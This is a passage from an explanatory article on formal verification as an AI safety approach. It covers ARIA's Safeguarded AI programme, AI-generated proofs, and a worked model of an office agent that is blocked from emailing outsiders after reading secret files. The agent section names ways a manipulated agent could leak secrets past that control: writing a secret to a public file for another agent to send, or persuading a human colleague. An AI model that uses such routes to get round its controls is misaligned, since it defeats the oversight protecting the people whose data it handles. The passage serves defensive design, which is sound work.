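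In April 2025 nine teams received funding to work towards such applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA later cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI, as Dalrymple explains in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon gain the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for this work went to modelling and proof tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

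ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, although existing projects will continue to their scheduled end. The focus is now cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects that share £22 million. They will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

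As of December 2026, the page reports no completed demonstration with a measured result. Its most detailed physical example is the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. The team is working with companies to develop and test tools.

ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result of its theory projects as a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. These languages should handle discrete and continuous change, chance, nondeterminism and neural networks together, so that engineers can combine models now in separate formats. Some of these projects have closed and others are still running.

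ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so it is not evidence that world models of physical systems failed. But the change means the programme, which ends in late 2027, will put less effort into testing the claim that critics doubt most.

### Software has a smaller environment

Critics and advocates largely agree about software. Hatfield-Dodds considers the approach suited to "well-understood closed domains" and likes the idea of using AI to build verified tools, though not as a replacement for other work on AI safety.

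ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains why cybersecurity environments are easier to model. An attacker who works only over a network can only send bits, so a proof that covers every sequence of bits covers everything the attacker can do, without a theory of the attacker's intentions. The same reasoning applies to the calls between a device driver and an operating system.

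ARIA's call leaves out social engineering, wrong settings, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. ARIA estimates that attacks without phishing, social engineering or supply-chain compromise account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of that cost. It warns that specifications may be incomplete. Its projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results.

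In an earlier US military research programme called HACMS, vehicles with formally verified components, including a crewed helicopter, withstood such attacks by experts. The main difficulty was the amount of labour verification required. Verifying seL4, the small operating-system core used in the programme, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

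AI is reducing the effort that formal verification requires. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude used tools from the company Theorem to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Software turned each test into a formal specification, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure.

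The proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof language Rocq, far more than people could read, but a proof checker can check them automatically. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The environment model contains every input up to the size limit, but it does not include processor faults or ways of calling the library that the original test never tried.

Similar methods can sometimes replace a network altogether. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of the original proposal, describes software that extracted the addition method a small network had learned and rewrote it as Python code. The verifier Dafny then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The approach works here because addition, unlike recognising a pedestrian, has a short, exact specification.

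### Modelling an agent's tools

Language models increasingly act as agents, which use software tools to read files, send messages or run programs. Engineers can model the tools even if they cannot predict what the language model will do.

Suppose an office agent can read files and send emails. Each file is marked public or secret. The world model has one variable, *t*, which starts as false and becomes true when the agent reads a secret file. A rule in the surrounding software blocks emails to outside addresses whenever *t* is true. The verifier treats the language model as able to request any action with any text at any time.

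The property is that the agent never emails an outsider after reading a secret file. Reading a secret file sets *t* to true, no action sets it back to false, and an outside email requires *t* to be false, so the property always holds. The proof applies to any language model, including one that an attacker has manipulated. The rule makes the agent less useful because it blocks even harmless outside emails after the agent has read a secret file.

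The result holds only if the list of tools is complete. If the real agent can also save files, it could copy a secret into a file marked public, and a second agent could email that file. Engineers can close this gap by also marking as secret everything the agent writes after reading a secret. This does not close every gap, because the agent could persuade a colleague, who is not in the model, to forward the information.

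Such models can also expose faults in the software that runs agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to write a formal model of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good way to find bugs, but say it does not yet show that the code is correct.

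### AI that writes both the model and the proof

AI can write more of the verified code, in addition to the proofs. ARIA's call cites a benchmark in which language models had to write programs with proofs from 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust), and 27% in Lean. *Who watches the watchers* reports that ten AI agents together used Lean to build and verify an implementation of zlib, a common format for compressed data.

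AI also helps write formal models of the machines that run AI. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions a start-up, SF-Tensor, that is using Lean to write a formal model of PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics processors. A correct formal model could help close the gap between the network in a proof and the program that runs.

The human work then moves to checking definitions. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to prove a protocol correct. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, its account of the project, reports that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of iterations. A full protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean, but the audit was still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

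A small proof checker can reject a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, but no such program can check whether a model matches the world. If an engineer asks an AI to prove that a car 40 m behind another is safe, the AI could succeed by assuming that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². The proof would be correct, but the following car would still hit a lead car that brakes at 12 m/s². Someone other than that AI should therefore set or test the assumptions.

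AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics, so the shortage of expert proof-writers is becoming less of an obstacle. Model accuracy is still an obstacle, and so is the lack of a formal definition of harm that covers everything a chatbot might say. Some questions about neural networks also require checking an exponential number of cases, which better proof search does not reduce. For software, most of the remaining work is in the specification and the assumptions about the machine.

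For physical systems and people, collecting evidence may be the slowest step. Engineers may need millions of independent runs to show that a model rarely misses real behaviour, and using AI to find proofs faster does not reduce the time those runs take.
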